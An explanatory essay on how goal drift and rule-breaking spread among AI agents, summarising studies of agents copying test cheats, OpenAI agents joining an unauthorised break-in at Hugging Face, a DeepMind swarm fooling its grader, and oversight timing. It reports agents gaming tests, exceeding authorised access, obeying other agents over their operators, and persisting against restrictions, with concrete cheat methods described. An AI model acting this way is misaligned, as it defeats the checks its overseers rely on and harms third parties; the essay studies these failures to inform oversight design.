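Agents commonly take over work by continuing from another agent's record. Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* recommends shared threads so that any person or agent can pick up where another left off. A talk summary from AI Engineer (2026) describes a method for long programming tasks in which each new session starts by reading a progress file from earlier sessions. Teams also mix stronger and weaker models, as in Anthropic's Research feature. A strong agent that continues a weaker one's work is in much the same position as the models in *Inherited Goal Drift*. Besides copying rule-breaking from peers that are still running, an agent can inherit drift from one that stopped days ago.

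The experiments differ somewhat from handoffs in practice, because they gave the new agent its predecessor's full record, while working teams often pass on only a short note. A note contains fewer past actions to copy, so the new agent should be less likely to continue the pattern. But a note also omits information, and Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* reports that some teams lost context at every handoff.

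A note can turn drift into an instruction. If C's progress file ends with "Next: make the assembly tool faster", a fresh agent will treat this as its task. An agent that never drifts would then stick to the wrong task more firmly than one that sometimes does. It could discover the mistake only if the file also contained the owner's original words.

*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) reports that task success fell from 87.3% to 50.6% in groups of agents that drifted, and that drift became detectable after a median of 73 interactions. These figures need care because they come from 847 simulated workflows, not observed deployments, and depend on Rath's assumptions about how agents behave over time. For example, regular summaries of the agents' history cut drift by about half in the simulation, but Chen ran real models and found that summaries can delete the rules that keep agents on course.

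### Goals that ought to change

An agent that never drifts could be dangerous if its goal is wrong. *Inherited Goal Drift* raises the concern that present agents are safe partly because they can't pursue a bad goal steadily for long, and that more steadfast ones may also resist correction. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) similarly notes that an agent that gives up at the first setback is useless for long projects, but one that persists against every obstacle may treat a person who tries to stop it as another obstacle. OpenAI saw a mild form of this when its long-running model kept looking for ways around restrictions that had made earlier models give up.

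The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that an agent should be uncertain about its goal. An agent that is sure it has understood the goal has no reason to let people change it, while one that thinks it may have misunderstood can learn from a correction. But an agent with this kind of doubt might also be easier to talk out of its goal, as happened in the trading test when stakeholders emailed the agents.

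The experiments suggest that an agent can resist drift and still accept correction. GPT-5.1 returned to its assigned goal after a takeover and switched goals when the researchers rewrote the system prompt. Qwen3-235B did neither, because it followed the existing record in both cases. Following the record can therefore make an agent drift from a good instruction and keep it from adopting a better one.

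But GPT-5.1 accepted a new goal only through the system prompt, and kept to the original every time a user message asked for a different one. This is desirable if the message comes from a stranger, but not if it comes from the shop's owner, who has no other way to reach the agent. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* counts a change of goal as drift only if no authenticated source has authorised it. Besides keeping to its goal, an agent that follows this rule needs a way to recognise who is entitled to change it.

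Even an agent that accepts a correction may not carry it out well. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) interrupted agents partway through 165 web tasks to add, correct or withdraw part of the request. When the interruption added a requirement, Claude Opus 4.5, the best of the six models, completed about 55% of the tasks within 30 further actions. The other five completed between 23% and 44%. Some of these failures probably happened because the web tasks were hard. In the tests where users corrected a mistaken request, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded more than half the time after receiving the correction, while agents that never received it almost always failed.

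## How a deviation spreads from one agent to others

An agent can also change course because of what other agents do. Suppose the owner of the online shop uses an automatic speed test to decide which changes go live. One helper can't make the pages fast enough, so it writes code that detects the test and sends it an almost empty page. The page passes, and the software lists the helper's code in the shared record as accepted. A second helper that reads this entry can learn that another agent cheated, that the system accepted the cheat, and how the cheat works.

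The owner's best remedy depends on why the second helper copies the cheat. If it copies because the system seems to permit cheating, correcting the label should stop it. If it copies because the entry gave it a method it lacked, the cheat can spread even when the entry is marked as rejected, and the owner would have to remove the code.

### A test that correct code cannot pass

Vaid separated these influences in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, fixing the design and analysis of each experiment before running it. Every agent received a programming problem with one wrong answer in its test file. For example, the test for a program that doubles numbers might expect 9 for the input 4. An honest agent submits correct code and fails this test, or stops and reports the fault. A cheating agent makes the test pass, perhaps with code that returns 9 whenever the input is 4. The instructions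 forbade such cheating in every experiment.

Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Vaid then formed teams of 4 and 16 with a shared record of the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round and whether it was accepted. In the first round the record was empty, yet 33% of the agents cheated. The cause was an extra sentence in the teams' instructions, which said that the system accepts any code that passes the tests they can see. Of 68 lone agents given this sentence, 30 cheated, while only 4 of 68 agents in teams did so after Vaid removed it.

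Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. This comparison may exaggerate the teammates' influence, because cheats are most common on the problems where agents are most tempted to cheat. In a later experiment, Vaid therefore controlled the number of accepted cheats in the record. With one accepted cheat instead of none, the cheating rate rose from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used in most of the experiments. With GPT-4.1, the rate was 9% without an accepted cheat and 86% with one. GPT-5.6 Terra reacted less strongly, going from 17% to 58%. Across ten comparisons, Vaid estimates that a teammate's accepted cheat multiplies an agent's odds of cheating by 119, which would raise a 10% chance of cheating to about 93%.

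### Permission and method

Vaid varied what the agents saw to find out why they copied. The table combines results for GPT-5.6 Luna from several experiments, so small differences between the rows mean little.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| An empty record | 6% |
| An empty record and the sentence on acceptance | 44% |
| A working cheat from an unnamed source | 20% |
| A teammate's cheat, almost always rejected by an AI reviewer | 34% |
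| A teammate's cheat, accepted but later reversed by an audit | 68% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 96% |

Permission and method each had an effect on its own, and almost every agent cheated when it had both. The agents often mentioned acceptance in their written reasoning. One wrote that "past team records suggest this approach was deemed acceptable". Written reasoning can leave out the real cause of an action, so the experiments that changed only the label are better evidence that permission matters.

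The AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat went on to cheat. Catching a cheat is therefore not enough to stop it from spreading if other agents can still read it. The code probably served mainly as proof that the test could be passed, rather than as a template, since every cheating agent in the first experiment wrote its own code.

Vaid also looked for signs of permission inside a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B. A probe, a simple detector trained on a model's internal numbers, gave 0 for an agent working alone and 1 for an agent told it may cheat. Agents that saw an accepted cheat scored 0.49, and agents that saw the same cheat without labels scored 0.35. The margins of error overlap, so this adds only a little support.

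### Warnings, new problems and larger networks

Warnings from honest agents worked well if they came before the system had accepted the cheat. A chat message naming the faulty test and the rule cut the number of agents that cheated from 54 of 84 to 18. Repeating the warning helped further. When an unlabelled record contained one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. But when the record marked the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning, compared with 20% when the cheat was unlabelled.

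The cheating carried over to new work within the same conversation. On a second problem with an empty record, 70% of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were closer, at 39% and 32%. As with inherited drift, a short note probably gives a new agent less to copy than a full record does.

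Vaid then planted one cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where every agent could see the code of six neighbours but no labels. When the honest agents stayed silent, cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the cheat to 30% three rounds later. When they gave warnings, it was 12% at that later point. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

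Some of the cheating in the networks may have had another cause. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, even though they had not seen any agent cheat. Which problem the agents were given mattered even more. On the second of the two problems that Vaid gave the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

All the experiments used programming problems with a faulty test, so agents had to choose between failing and cheating. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, though cheating can start unprompted, as it did in a Google DeepMind swarm of 100 agents that Clark described in *Import AI 472*. One model, Claude Opus 5.5, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

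### Different models, different cheats

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) found a different ordering of models in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*. They trained small open models in a way that led the models to cheat on coding tests, then gave fourteen models examples of the trained models' passing code from other tasks. One trained model had mostly learned to add a settings file that makes failed tests appear as passed. Another had mostly learned to end the test program before it records a failure. The table shows how often six of the fourteen models then cheated.

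| Model | 3 examples, mostly settings files | 10 examples, mostly settings files | 10 examples, mostly early endings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.5% | 84.9% | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.1% | 76.5% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.2% | 40.9% | 15.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.1% | 17.4% | 12.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

In Vaid's experiments, every OpenAI model copied cheats and the only Anthropic model never did. In Hu and colleagues' study, an Anthropic model copied cheats most often and an OpenAI model almost never did. The two studies had no closed models in common and used different cheats, so they don't support a general ranking of companies. Hu and colleagues point out that a model may fail to copy a cheat because it can't carry it out. This might explain the low copying rates of many open models, but not the behaviour of Claude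 Opus 5.5, which recognised and reported the faulty test.

The form of the cheat also mattered. A settings file looks like an ordinary part of a test setup that a careful programmer might reuse, while a command that ends the program has no obvious connection to the task.

Hu and colleagues also studied whether a cheat persists after the agent that introduced it has left. A simplified version of their analysis shows what this depends on. Let *x* be the share of cheats among the passing submissions that agents hand on. Each new agent sees *k* of these submissions. It cheats with probability *θ* if exactly one is a cheat, and solves the task honestly with probability *u* if none is. Assume that agents which see no cheat don't invent one. While cheats are rare, about *kx* of the agents see one, so about *kθx* of all attempts are new cheats and about *u* are honest solutions. The share of cheats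 is therefore multiplied at each step by about

*kθ* / *u*.

With five examples (*k* = 5) and a one-in-ten chance of copying (*θ* = 0.1), the factor is about 0.6 if agents solve 80% of their tasks honestly, so the cheat dies out. If they solve only 25% honestly, the factor is 2, and the share of cheats doubles at each step until cheats are common. Cheats spread more easily on hard tasks because few honest solutions compete with them. Vaid's faulty tests were an extreme case because no correct program could pass them.

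The experiments fit this pattern. Honest solutions generally diluted the cheats across all tasks, but on hard tasks several models kept cheating after the original source had left. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, early endings became more common along the chain, and the code that agents passed on contained more frequent and more persuasive justifications, so later agents received a reason for the cheat as well as the method.

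A group can also shift towards cheating even if no more agents copy the cheat. Hu and colleagues found that lead agents could favour cheating agents when assigning tasks, even though the leads didn't adopt the cheat themselves.

### Agents that joined an unauthorised group

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking ability, intending each to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and around 700 later took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined about 1,300 records of what individual agents did and wrote, including their reasoning.

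The agents wanted to pass the test, and many had an impossible task. Hundreds of them came to share a mistaken reading of what the test required, believing that an automatic scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating, so they looked for information about the scorer on Hugging Face's systems. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its scorer made no such check, and many agents had found the answer days before.

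Of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main phase of the attack, over 90% quickly joined in. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought the group's research would be broadly useful and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers".

Most of the agents had the same problem before they met, so they had reason to cooperate even without adopting a new goal. Some went further, and one reasoned, "Task originally exploit challenge; we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary." Others ran experiments for the group that were likely to ruin their own tasks. Recruiters looked for agents with little of their budget left and told at least one that it had no score to lose, so these experiments may not always have been a sacrifice. Work assigned by one agent could also reach many others. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents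 at random and found that nine had received tasks that traced back to one coordinator.

An agent could also treat a message from another agent as permission. One agent had stopped because running code on Hugging Face's systems seemed unauthorised. When another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the first agent took this as authorisation and continued, although the other had no authority to give it. Some agents instead read the board, judged the activity unethical and left, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

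The 90% figure covers only agents that had already found the board, usually while looking for a way to cheat, so it doesn't show how often an agent with a solvable task would join such a group. The agents also ran without many of OpenAI's usual safeguards. In later tests, OpenAI found that its normal ChatGPT set-up could make models over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. Wijk and colleagues used AI agents to read most of the records, and these agents made mistakes, so the overall pattern is more certain than any single anecdote.

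An earlier incident in 2026, which OpenAI calls the "wiki incident", is weaker evidence of agents taking on a group's aim. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports that agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's posted 18,000 messages under 3,700 names on a public German wiki over six weeks. They asked one another for test answers and pooled their results. This helped each agent with its own task, so they could cooperate without putting a group's aim above their own. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI considered the incident similar to cases of misalignment it had already disclosed.

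### What training as a helper may teach

OpenAI says four problems contributed to the Hugging Face incident, one of which was that agents adopted goals from one another. It believes the unauthorised communication began when models carried over habits from multi-agent training to tasks they were supposed to do alone. According to OpenAI's technical report, as quoted by CyberScoop, the main model involved was trained for persistence and collaboration between agents. Anderson writes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that OpenAI also thinks training agents to work as helpers played an important part in making them defer to others.

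This explanation is plausible because a helper is supposed to treat another agent's message as its task. If its training never includes messages from agents with no right to direct it, the model may learn to follow any agent that sounds like a lead agent. But nobody has published a comparison of the same model with and without this training. Anderson notes that Anthropic's Mythos 5 also coordinated without permission during tests by the UK AI Security Institute, though apparently less seriously. Anthropic probably trains helpers in a similar way, so this case doesn't show whether such training is the cause.

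### Do groups become more ambitious?

Anderson expects groups of misaligned agents to have more ambitious goals than the agents that form them. He gives three reasons:

- Formation: an ambitious goal takes more resources, so an agent pursuing one is more likely to get stuck and look for others to help.
- Drift: if agents in a group occasionally acquire new goals, the ambitious ones give them more reason to influence other agents, so these goals spread further.
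- Selection: when developers shut groups down, the most persistent and best hidden ones survive.

Anderson considers the Hugging Face incident mixed evidence for the argument. In its favour, the agents mostly looked for others after getting stuck, and they set up a new message board after OpenAI unknowingly cleared the first. But the group never moved beyond the modest goal of passing its tests, even as it gained more access and members. He also says it is unclear whether ambitious goals spread better after accounting for how often agents try to spread them.

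The favourable evidence is weaker than it looks. Any agent, however ambitious, can get stuck if its task is impossible. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. The second board may have appeared because OpenAI again gave agents impossible tasks and a shared system, not because a persistent group had survived. An agent can also pursue a small goal stubbornly, so persistence does not imply ambition.

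In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested the claim about drift more directly by studying ideas and goals that lead agents that adopt them to pass them on. They placed one agent with such an idea among five others working on a coding project. They counted another agent as converted only if its memory file clearly advocated the idea.

The harmful ideas spread less easily than the harmless ones. The idea that AI should dominate people spread among agents running Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 32B, but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Haiku agents did take up the cause of whales, and in one run they left their coding tasks to write software for translating whale calls. Adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to the system prompt made agents almost immune to them.

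Papadopoulos and colleagues then passed ideas along chains of up to ten agents, wiping each agent's context after it had met the next, so an agent could keep the idea only in its files. If each meeting converts the other agent with probability *p*, an idea tends to spread when every converted agent meets more than 1/*p* others, which means at least seven at *p* = 0.16.

Many ideas became milder as they passed along these chains but spread just as well. One message about the supremacy of AI turned into a promise to maintain a protocol until people had decided what it was for. Another began as a call for American dominance and ended as a remark about the software the agents ran on. The agents retold the ideas in their own words and mixed them with their existing instructions to be helpful. These chains drifted towards goals the agents found easier to accept, the opposite of what Anderson expects.

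One exception fits his third reason better. To find ideas that would spread, Papadopoulos and colleagues had a language model produce variants and kept the most successful ones. Some of the surviving variants included instructions for agents to copy the text word for word, which could preserve even a harmful idea over many steps. Selection can therefore favour a harmful message that resists change. But this selection was deliberate, so the experiment doesn't show how often such messages would arise by themselves.

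### Traits that pass without anyone mentioning them

A developer can search messages for an argument about whales or AI supremacy, but some influences don't depend on a message's meaning. Language models can link a concept to tokens that seem unrelated to it. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites work by Zur and others in which reading the number 087 made a model more likely to favour owls.

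Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Thought Virus*, tested whether such a bias can spread through a group. They gave one of six agents a prompt of this kind and let the agents communicate in two arrangements. The bias weakened as it spread, but it reached the whole network, and the other agents still named the concept more often than usual. A preference for a concept is much simpler than a goal such as "make the site faster", so this result doesn't show that agents can pick up a whole task in the same way.

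A related effect, subliminal learning, requires training. A model trained on number sequences from another model can acquire that model's preferences if both started from the same base model. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* cites evidence that the transfer depends on a few tokens where models with different preferences would choose differently. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a trait can also pass through the scores that one model, acting as a judge, gives another during training. This didn't happen with every pair of traits, and the researchers detected no transfer when the judge ran on a different underlying model.

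Agents' weights don't change when they only read one another's messages, so subliminal learning can't affect them during a task. It could matter later if a developer trains the next model on the group's output. Copies of one model are the most exposed, because subliminal learning requires a shared base model.

### A thousand agents that agree on nothing in particular

Agents can also converge when none of them has a deviation to spread. In experiments described in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024), each agent started with one of two meaningless options. Agents then saw all the others' choices and chose again, one at a time. Öz (2026) explains in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* that they had no memory of earlier rounds, no reward for agreeing and no instruction to follow the majority. Most models still tended to follow the majority.

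Let *m* be the share of agents choosing option A minus the share choosing option B. The probability that an agent chooses A is then

*P*(*m*) = ½ [tanh(*βm*) + 1],

where *β*, the majority force, measures how strongly the model follows the majority. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, so an agent is undecided when the group is evenly split and almost certain to conform when a strong majority meets a large *β*.

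Suppose 60% of the agents have chosen A, so *m* = 0.2. If *β* = 0.5, the next agent chooses A with probability 0.55, and the majority tends to shrink. If *β* = 2, the probability is 0.69, and the majority tends to grow until about 98% have chosen A. The boundary between these two outcomes is *β* = 1. Physicists use the same formula to model magnets, in which many atoms come to point in the same direction.

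The majority force usually falls as the group grows, which limits how many agents can reach agreement. The limit was around 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and roughly 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still converged at 1,000, the largest size tested. All four models are now old. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) attributes the limit to how well agents perceive the majority. In its tests, agents recognised a three-to-one majority at every group size, but recognised narrow majorities less reliably as the list of choices grew.

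The thousand agents agreed without pursuing any objective, so they had no shared goal in either the loose or the strict sense. An observer who sees such agreement therefore can't conclude that the agents are working towards something together. Agreement is also poor evidence that the choice is right, because each agent may only have counted the others' choices.

Conformity can even keep a group on a choice that its members would reject individually. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) adds each agent's own preference to the model as a bias *h*, so that in the simplest version *βm* becomes *βm* + *h*. With *β* = 2 and *h* = 0.2, an agent in an evenly divided group chooses A 60% of the time. If 95% of the group has settled on B, the same agent chooses B 96% of the time, and the group stays there for a long time. The study estimates that such states were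 possible in 60% of cases for Gemini and 30% for ChatGPT. Replacing the agents one by one would not change the group's choice, because each newcomer would see the same majority.

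## What speed changes

A way of cheating or a majority opinion can spread through a network of agents in a few rounds of messages, and a fast group may finish those rounds before a person has read the first. Anthropic points out that existing institutions assume oversight at human speed is enough. But whether speed makes a group more likely to drift from its goal depends on which parts of the process get faster.

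### Three rates

Three rates matter here:

- the work rate, or how much the agents do in an hour;
- the comparison rate, or how often they check their goals against each other's;
- the correction rate, or how often someone or something outside the group can put them right.

Suppose each of the online shop's agents makes one change an hour. The agents compare their interpretations of "faster" after every four changes, and the owner looks at the site once a day, when each agent has made 24 changes. If the agents speed up to one change every ten seconds, they still compare interpretations after every four changes, which is now every 40 seconds. The owner still looks once a day, but by then each agent has made 8,640 changes.

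The agents communicate exactly as much per change as before, but the owner intervenes 360 times less often per change. If the owner had sped up by the same factor, the fast group would do what the slow one did, only sooner.

### Staying together while moving away

A simple model shows the difference between comparing goals and correcting them. Each of 100 agents has a number that represents its reading of the goal, where 0 is what the owner meant. Each unit of work moves an agent's number up or down by a random step with a variance of 1, so a typical step is about 1. After every four steps, the agents share their numbers and all adopt the average.

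After *k* independent steps, the variance is *k* and the typical distance is √*k*. Between comparisons, an agent therefore strays about √4 = 2 from the group's mean. The mean also moves. The average of 100 independent steps has variance 1/100, so after 10,000 steps the mean has variance 100 and is typically 10 away from 0. If the agents' errors are identical, averaging doesn't cancel them, and the mean is typically 100 away from 0.

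The model is a variant of one in *Distributed average consensus with least-mean-square deviation* (Xiao, Boyd and Kim, 2007). In that paper's model, each agent moves towards its neighbours' values at every step and then picks up a random error. The agents' distances from their mean settle at a steady level. A designer can lower that level by choosing how much weight each agent gives to each neighbour, but no choice of weights stops the mean from wandering. (Xiao and colleagues print the variance of the mean as *t* after *t* steps, but for *n* independent errors of variance 1 it should be *t*/*n*.) One of their applications is a network of clocks, which can agree with each other while all showing the wrong time.

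The table gives typical distances for 100 agents after 10,000 steps. The third row assumes a correlation of 0.1 between any two agents' errors. In the last two rows, one agent always keeps its number at 0 but still takes part in the averaging.

| Arrangement | Agent's distance from the group's mean | Mean's distance from the original goal |
|---|---|---|
| No comparison, independent errors | 100 | 10 |
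| Comparison every 4 steps, independent errors | 2 | 10 |
| Comparison every 4 steps, slightly correlated errors | 1.9 | 33 |
| Comparison every 4 steps, identical errors | 0 | 100 |
| One agent fixed at 0, others with independent errors | 2 | 1.4 |
| One agent fixed at 0, others with identical errors | 0 | 14 |

When errors are independent, comparing goals leaves each agent about 10 from the original goal instead of 100. Even a slight correlation removes much of this benefit, and adding agents barely helps. With a correlation of 0.1, a group of 1,000 would still end up about 32 away. Agents with correlated errors also stay slightly closer together, so an observer who judged the group by how closely its agents agree would think it was doing better. Copies of one model, which often behave identically, are likely to be in the lower half of this range.

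The fixed agent works as an outside reference. *Consensus and Cooperation in Networked Multi-Agent Systems* (Olfati-Saber, Fax and Murray, 2007) describes the version without random errors, in which a single agent that never changes its value eventually pulls all the others to it. If two agents hold different fixed values, the group never agrees. A file with the owner's original words can serve as the reference instead of a person, and the agents can consult it as often as they need to. But a fixed agent with the wrong goal would pull the group toward that goal just as effectively.

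In the model, speed matters only because faster agents take more steps between corrections. If the owner resets every agent to 0 once a day, the slow group's mean moves about √(24/100) ≈ 0.5 before each reset, and the fast group's moves about √(8,640/100) ≈ 9.3. If the fast agents checked each other's numbers after every step, they would stay closer together, but their mean would still move by about 9.3.

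The model simplifies by treating goals as numbers and drift as purely random. Real drift can have a preferred direction, as it did in the coding agents that drifted most easily towards values they already held. A steady push of 0.05 per step would move the mean by 500 in 10,000 steps, regardless of how many agents there were or how often they communicated. The model therefore probably understates how far groups of similar agents would drift.

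### Reacting to old information

Late messages can also make agents overcorrect, as people do with a shower that takes several seconds to respond to the tap. Someone who keeps turning the tap until the water feels right will turn it too far, then too far back.

In *Consensus problems in networks of agents with switching topology and time-delays* (2004), Olfati-Saber and Murray work out when such overshooting prevents agreement. Each agent *i* continuously adjusts its number *x*ᵢ towards those of its neighbours *j*, but it sees the situation as it was a time τ ago:

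d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = Σⱼ [*x*ⱼ(*t* − τ) − *x*ᵢ(*t* − τ)]

If links work in both directions and connect the whole group, the agents converge on their average from every starting point exactly when

τ < π/(2λ).

Here λ is the largest eigenvalue of the network's Laplacian, a matrix with each agent's number of neighbours on its diagonal and −1 for every linked pair. It measures how fast the network reacts to the kind of disagreement it corrects most strongly. If the delay exceeds the limit, the agents overshoot each other by growing amounts.

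In a complete network, where every agent hears every other, λ equals the number of agents. If an agent with a single neighbour would start closing the gap between them at a rate of 100% per minute, a network of ten agents can tolerate a delay of π/20 minutes, or 9.4 seconds. A network of a thousand can tolerate only 0.094 seconds, because each agent adds up the pull of 999 others and moves a hundred times as fast as it would in the network of ten.

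Appointing a lead agent doesn't remove the problem. One lead linked to 999 helpers also gives λ = 1,000, and therefore the same limit, because the lead still reacts to everyone at once. Olfati-Saber and colleagues warn that networks with such hubs are fragile and advise engineers against building them for this purpose. If each agent has only four neighbours, λ cannot exceed 8, so even a thousand agents can tolerate a delay of about 12 seconds. Regular networks with few links reach agreement slowly, but redirecting some links at random can speed them up without creating hubs. For 1,000 agents with ten neighbours each, this can raise the measure of speed more than 1,500-fold.

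Dense groups can also avoid the limit if each agent moves towards the average of the others instead of adding up their separate pulls. In a complete network, λ then stays close to 1, and a thousand agents can tolerate a delay of about 94 seconds. The risk therefore comes more from agents treating every message as a separate reason to change course than from the number of messages.

The limit also assumes that an agent's information about itself is old, as it is when agents steer by a dashboard showing the website, including their own changes, as it was some minutes ago. If agents compare old messages with their own current state, a connected group in this model can agree despite any fixed delay, although it may not settle on its original average. Results vary for more complicated systems. *Stability and Convergence Analysis of Multi-Agent Consensus with Communication Delays* (Badran, Aryankia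 and Selmic, 2025) studies agents with both a position and a velocity, and notes that delay often slows agreement without preventing it.

As with drift, speeding up everything equally, including the arrival of information, changes nothing. But agents that react ten times as fast tolerate only a tenth of the delay, so they are worse off if a slow build tool or a person's approval still holds up their information.

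### Fast work without coordination

In Anthropic's job-queue run, agents raised their work rate and never compared plans, and the system accepted only 117 of their 2.4 million requests. An agent that sends requests more often than the others may get ahead of them, but when all the agents do so, none gains an advantage and the system has to handle the extra requests.

If 100 agents each ran a program that sent 30 requests per second, they would make about 2.3 million requests in 13 minutes. A person who checked every half hour could miss the entire build-up. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents can agree on rules for sharing the system, but adds that its success would depend on how people prompt the agents and how likely the model is to cooperate.

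### Twenty-seven minutes in a mathematics swarm

The 100 agents in Google DeepMind's swarm could communicate through a forum and private messages. Clark summarises the experiment from DeepMind's paper, *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* (2026). The agents ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro and worked on 71 mathematics problems, ranging from simple exercises to unsolved conjectures. They were told in their system prompt not to cheat, and that any proof that got around the checks would be rejected. The software added every proof the automatic grader accepted to a library that all the agents could read.

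In the first 57 minutes, the swarm correctly solved 37 problems. Then one agent found it could fool the grader by overriding the notation in a problem. The trick spread through the library, and later through messages, and within 27 minutes the grader had accepted proofs for the remaining 34 problems. The rate of accepted proofs rose from one every 92 seconds to one every 48, although the remaining problems were presumably harder, so on a chart the cheating would have looked like faster progress.

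Only 14% of the agents used the exploit to cheat, 9% readily and 5% after hesitating. Some that gave in had seen false proofs enter the library and decided that the threat in the prompt was a bluff. Others gave up on honest work because a problem disappeared from the pool as soon as anyone had an accepted proof, so a cheating agent could take it from one that had worked far harder on it.

Another 24% of the agents refused to cheat and objected. One filed bug reports, demanded disqualifications and stopped proving theorems until the organisers restored the rules. A second announced on the public board that the results were a sham, and several proposed repairs to the grader. But the agents couldn't dispute a proof, remove it from the library or penalise its author, and nobody was monitoring the complaints channel. The remaining 62% never learned of the exploit. DeepMind attributes this to how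 quickly the cheating agents took the open problems.

If every agent had worked at a hundredth of the speed, the same 14% could still have taken the same 34 problems while the same majority concentrated on their own proofs. But the episode would have lasted 45 hours instead of 27 minutes, long enough for the organisers to read the bug reports and close the loophole. This was a single run with one flawed grader, so its percentages are weak evidence about other swarms, but it does show that objectors can outnumber cheats and still fail to protect the task.

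### A five-second pause

Clark compares the episode to a flash crash, a sudden collapse of prices in a market where computers do much of the trading. In the best-known case, on 6 May 2010, US share indexes fell by a further 5% to 6% within minutes and then rebounded, according to the official summary quoted in *Flash Crash report released* (2010). The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* lists the findings on the causes by staff from two US regulators, the SEC and the CFTC.

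WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reports that regulators traced the crash to a trader selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index. The trader's program sold at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. Volume is a poor guide in a panic because fast traders also raise it by passing the same contracts back and forth.

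A simplified calculation shows how the program's own sales could cause it to sell more. If each contract it sells changes hands *k* times within a minute, those trades cause it to sell 0.09*k* more contracts in the next minute for each one sold. When *k* is 5, this effect dies out. When *k* is above about 11, sales grow without any new reason to sell.

FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that automated trading had become so fast that more than 27,000 contracts changed hands in about 15 seconds. At 2:45:28 p.m., a safeguard at the CME exchange stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. Selling pressure eased, buyers came forward and prices began to recover. The pause interrupted the spiral even though the program that had started it kept selling until 2:51.

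Five seconds is too short for a person to work out what has gone wrong. It may have been enough for buyers who had their own view of what the contracts were worth and who acted as an outside reference for the price. *sec cftc issues report on may 6 2010* (2010) reproduces the official report's conclusion that a pause can give participants time to reconsider their strategies and give algorithms time to reset.

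The pause covered only one market, and a second crisis followed in individual shares. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reports that in June 2010 the SEC approved five-minute halts across all US markets for any stock whose price moved 10% within five minutes. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, a committee advising the regulators thought the five-second pause had worked well but might be too short after major news.

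Pausing a group of agents would be harder than pausing trading on an exchange. An exchange can use price to decide when to pause, but drift from a goal has no comparable measure. Disagreement among the agents is a poor substitute, because they can all drift far from the goal while still agreeing with one another. In the DeepMind swarm, the first bug report could have triggered a pause, but a hostile agent could then have stopped the work repeatedly by filing false reports.

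The agents would also resume with the same contexts and shared record. A trading program can reset its parameters during a halt, but an agent that was copying cheats from a library will still have access to them afterwards. Somebody has to correct the record during the pause, or at least restate the original goal to the agents.

### Fast warnings and fast repairs

Speed can also help a group keep to its goal. If the amount of work is fixed, faster agents drift no further than slow ones. In the averaging model, a job of 400 steps moves the group's mean by about 2 whether it takes a month or an hour. An owner who gets the result in an hour can inspect it, restate the goal and restart the agents before a slow group would have finished its first few steps. This works only if the owner can undo the agents' actions and doesn't use the time saved to give them 360 times as much work.

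Warnings and repairs also travel as fast as the problems they address. Suppose one agent in a group of 1,000 starts cheating, and the number of cheating agents doubles every minute. A monitoring program that reacts after three minutes finds eight of them, whereas a person who reacts after half an hour finds that all 1,000 have been cheating for 20 minutes. If the agents and the program all become ten times as fast, the program will still find eight, after 18 seconds. Early warnings seem worth having, since warnings in Vaid's experiments worked far better before the system had accepted a cheat than afterwards.

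The DeepMind swarm partly supports this case. Agents identified the exploit, explained it and proposed repairs in the same short run, probably sooner than a person reading the proofs could have. Clark draws the hopeful conclusion that people can use the agents' own channels to detect deception and intervene. DeepMind recommends communication tools that people can audit, along with graduated penalties and ways to resolve disputes.

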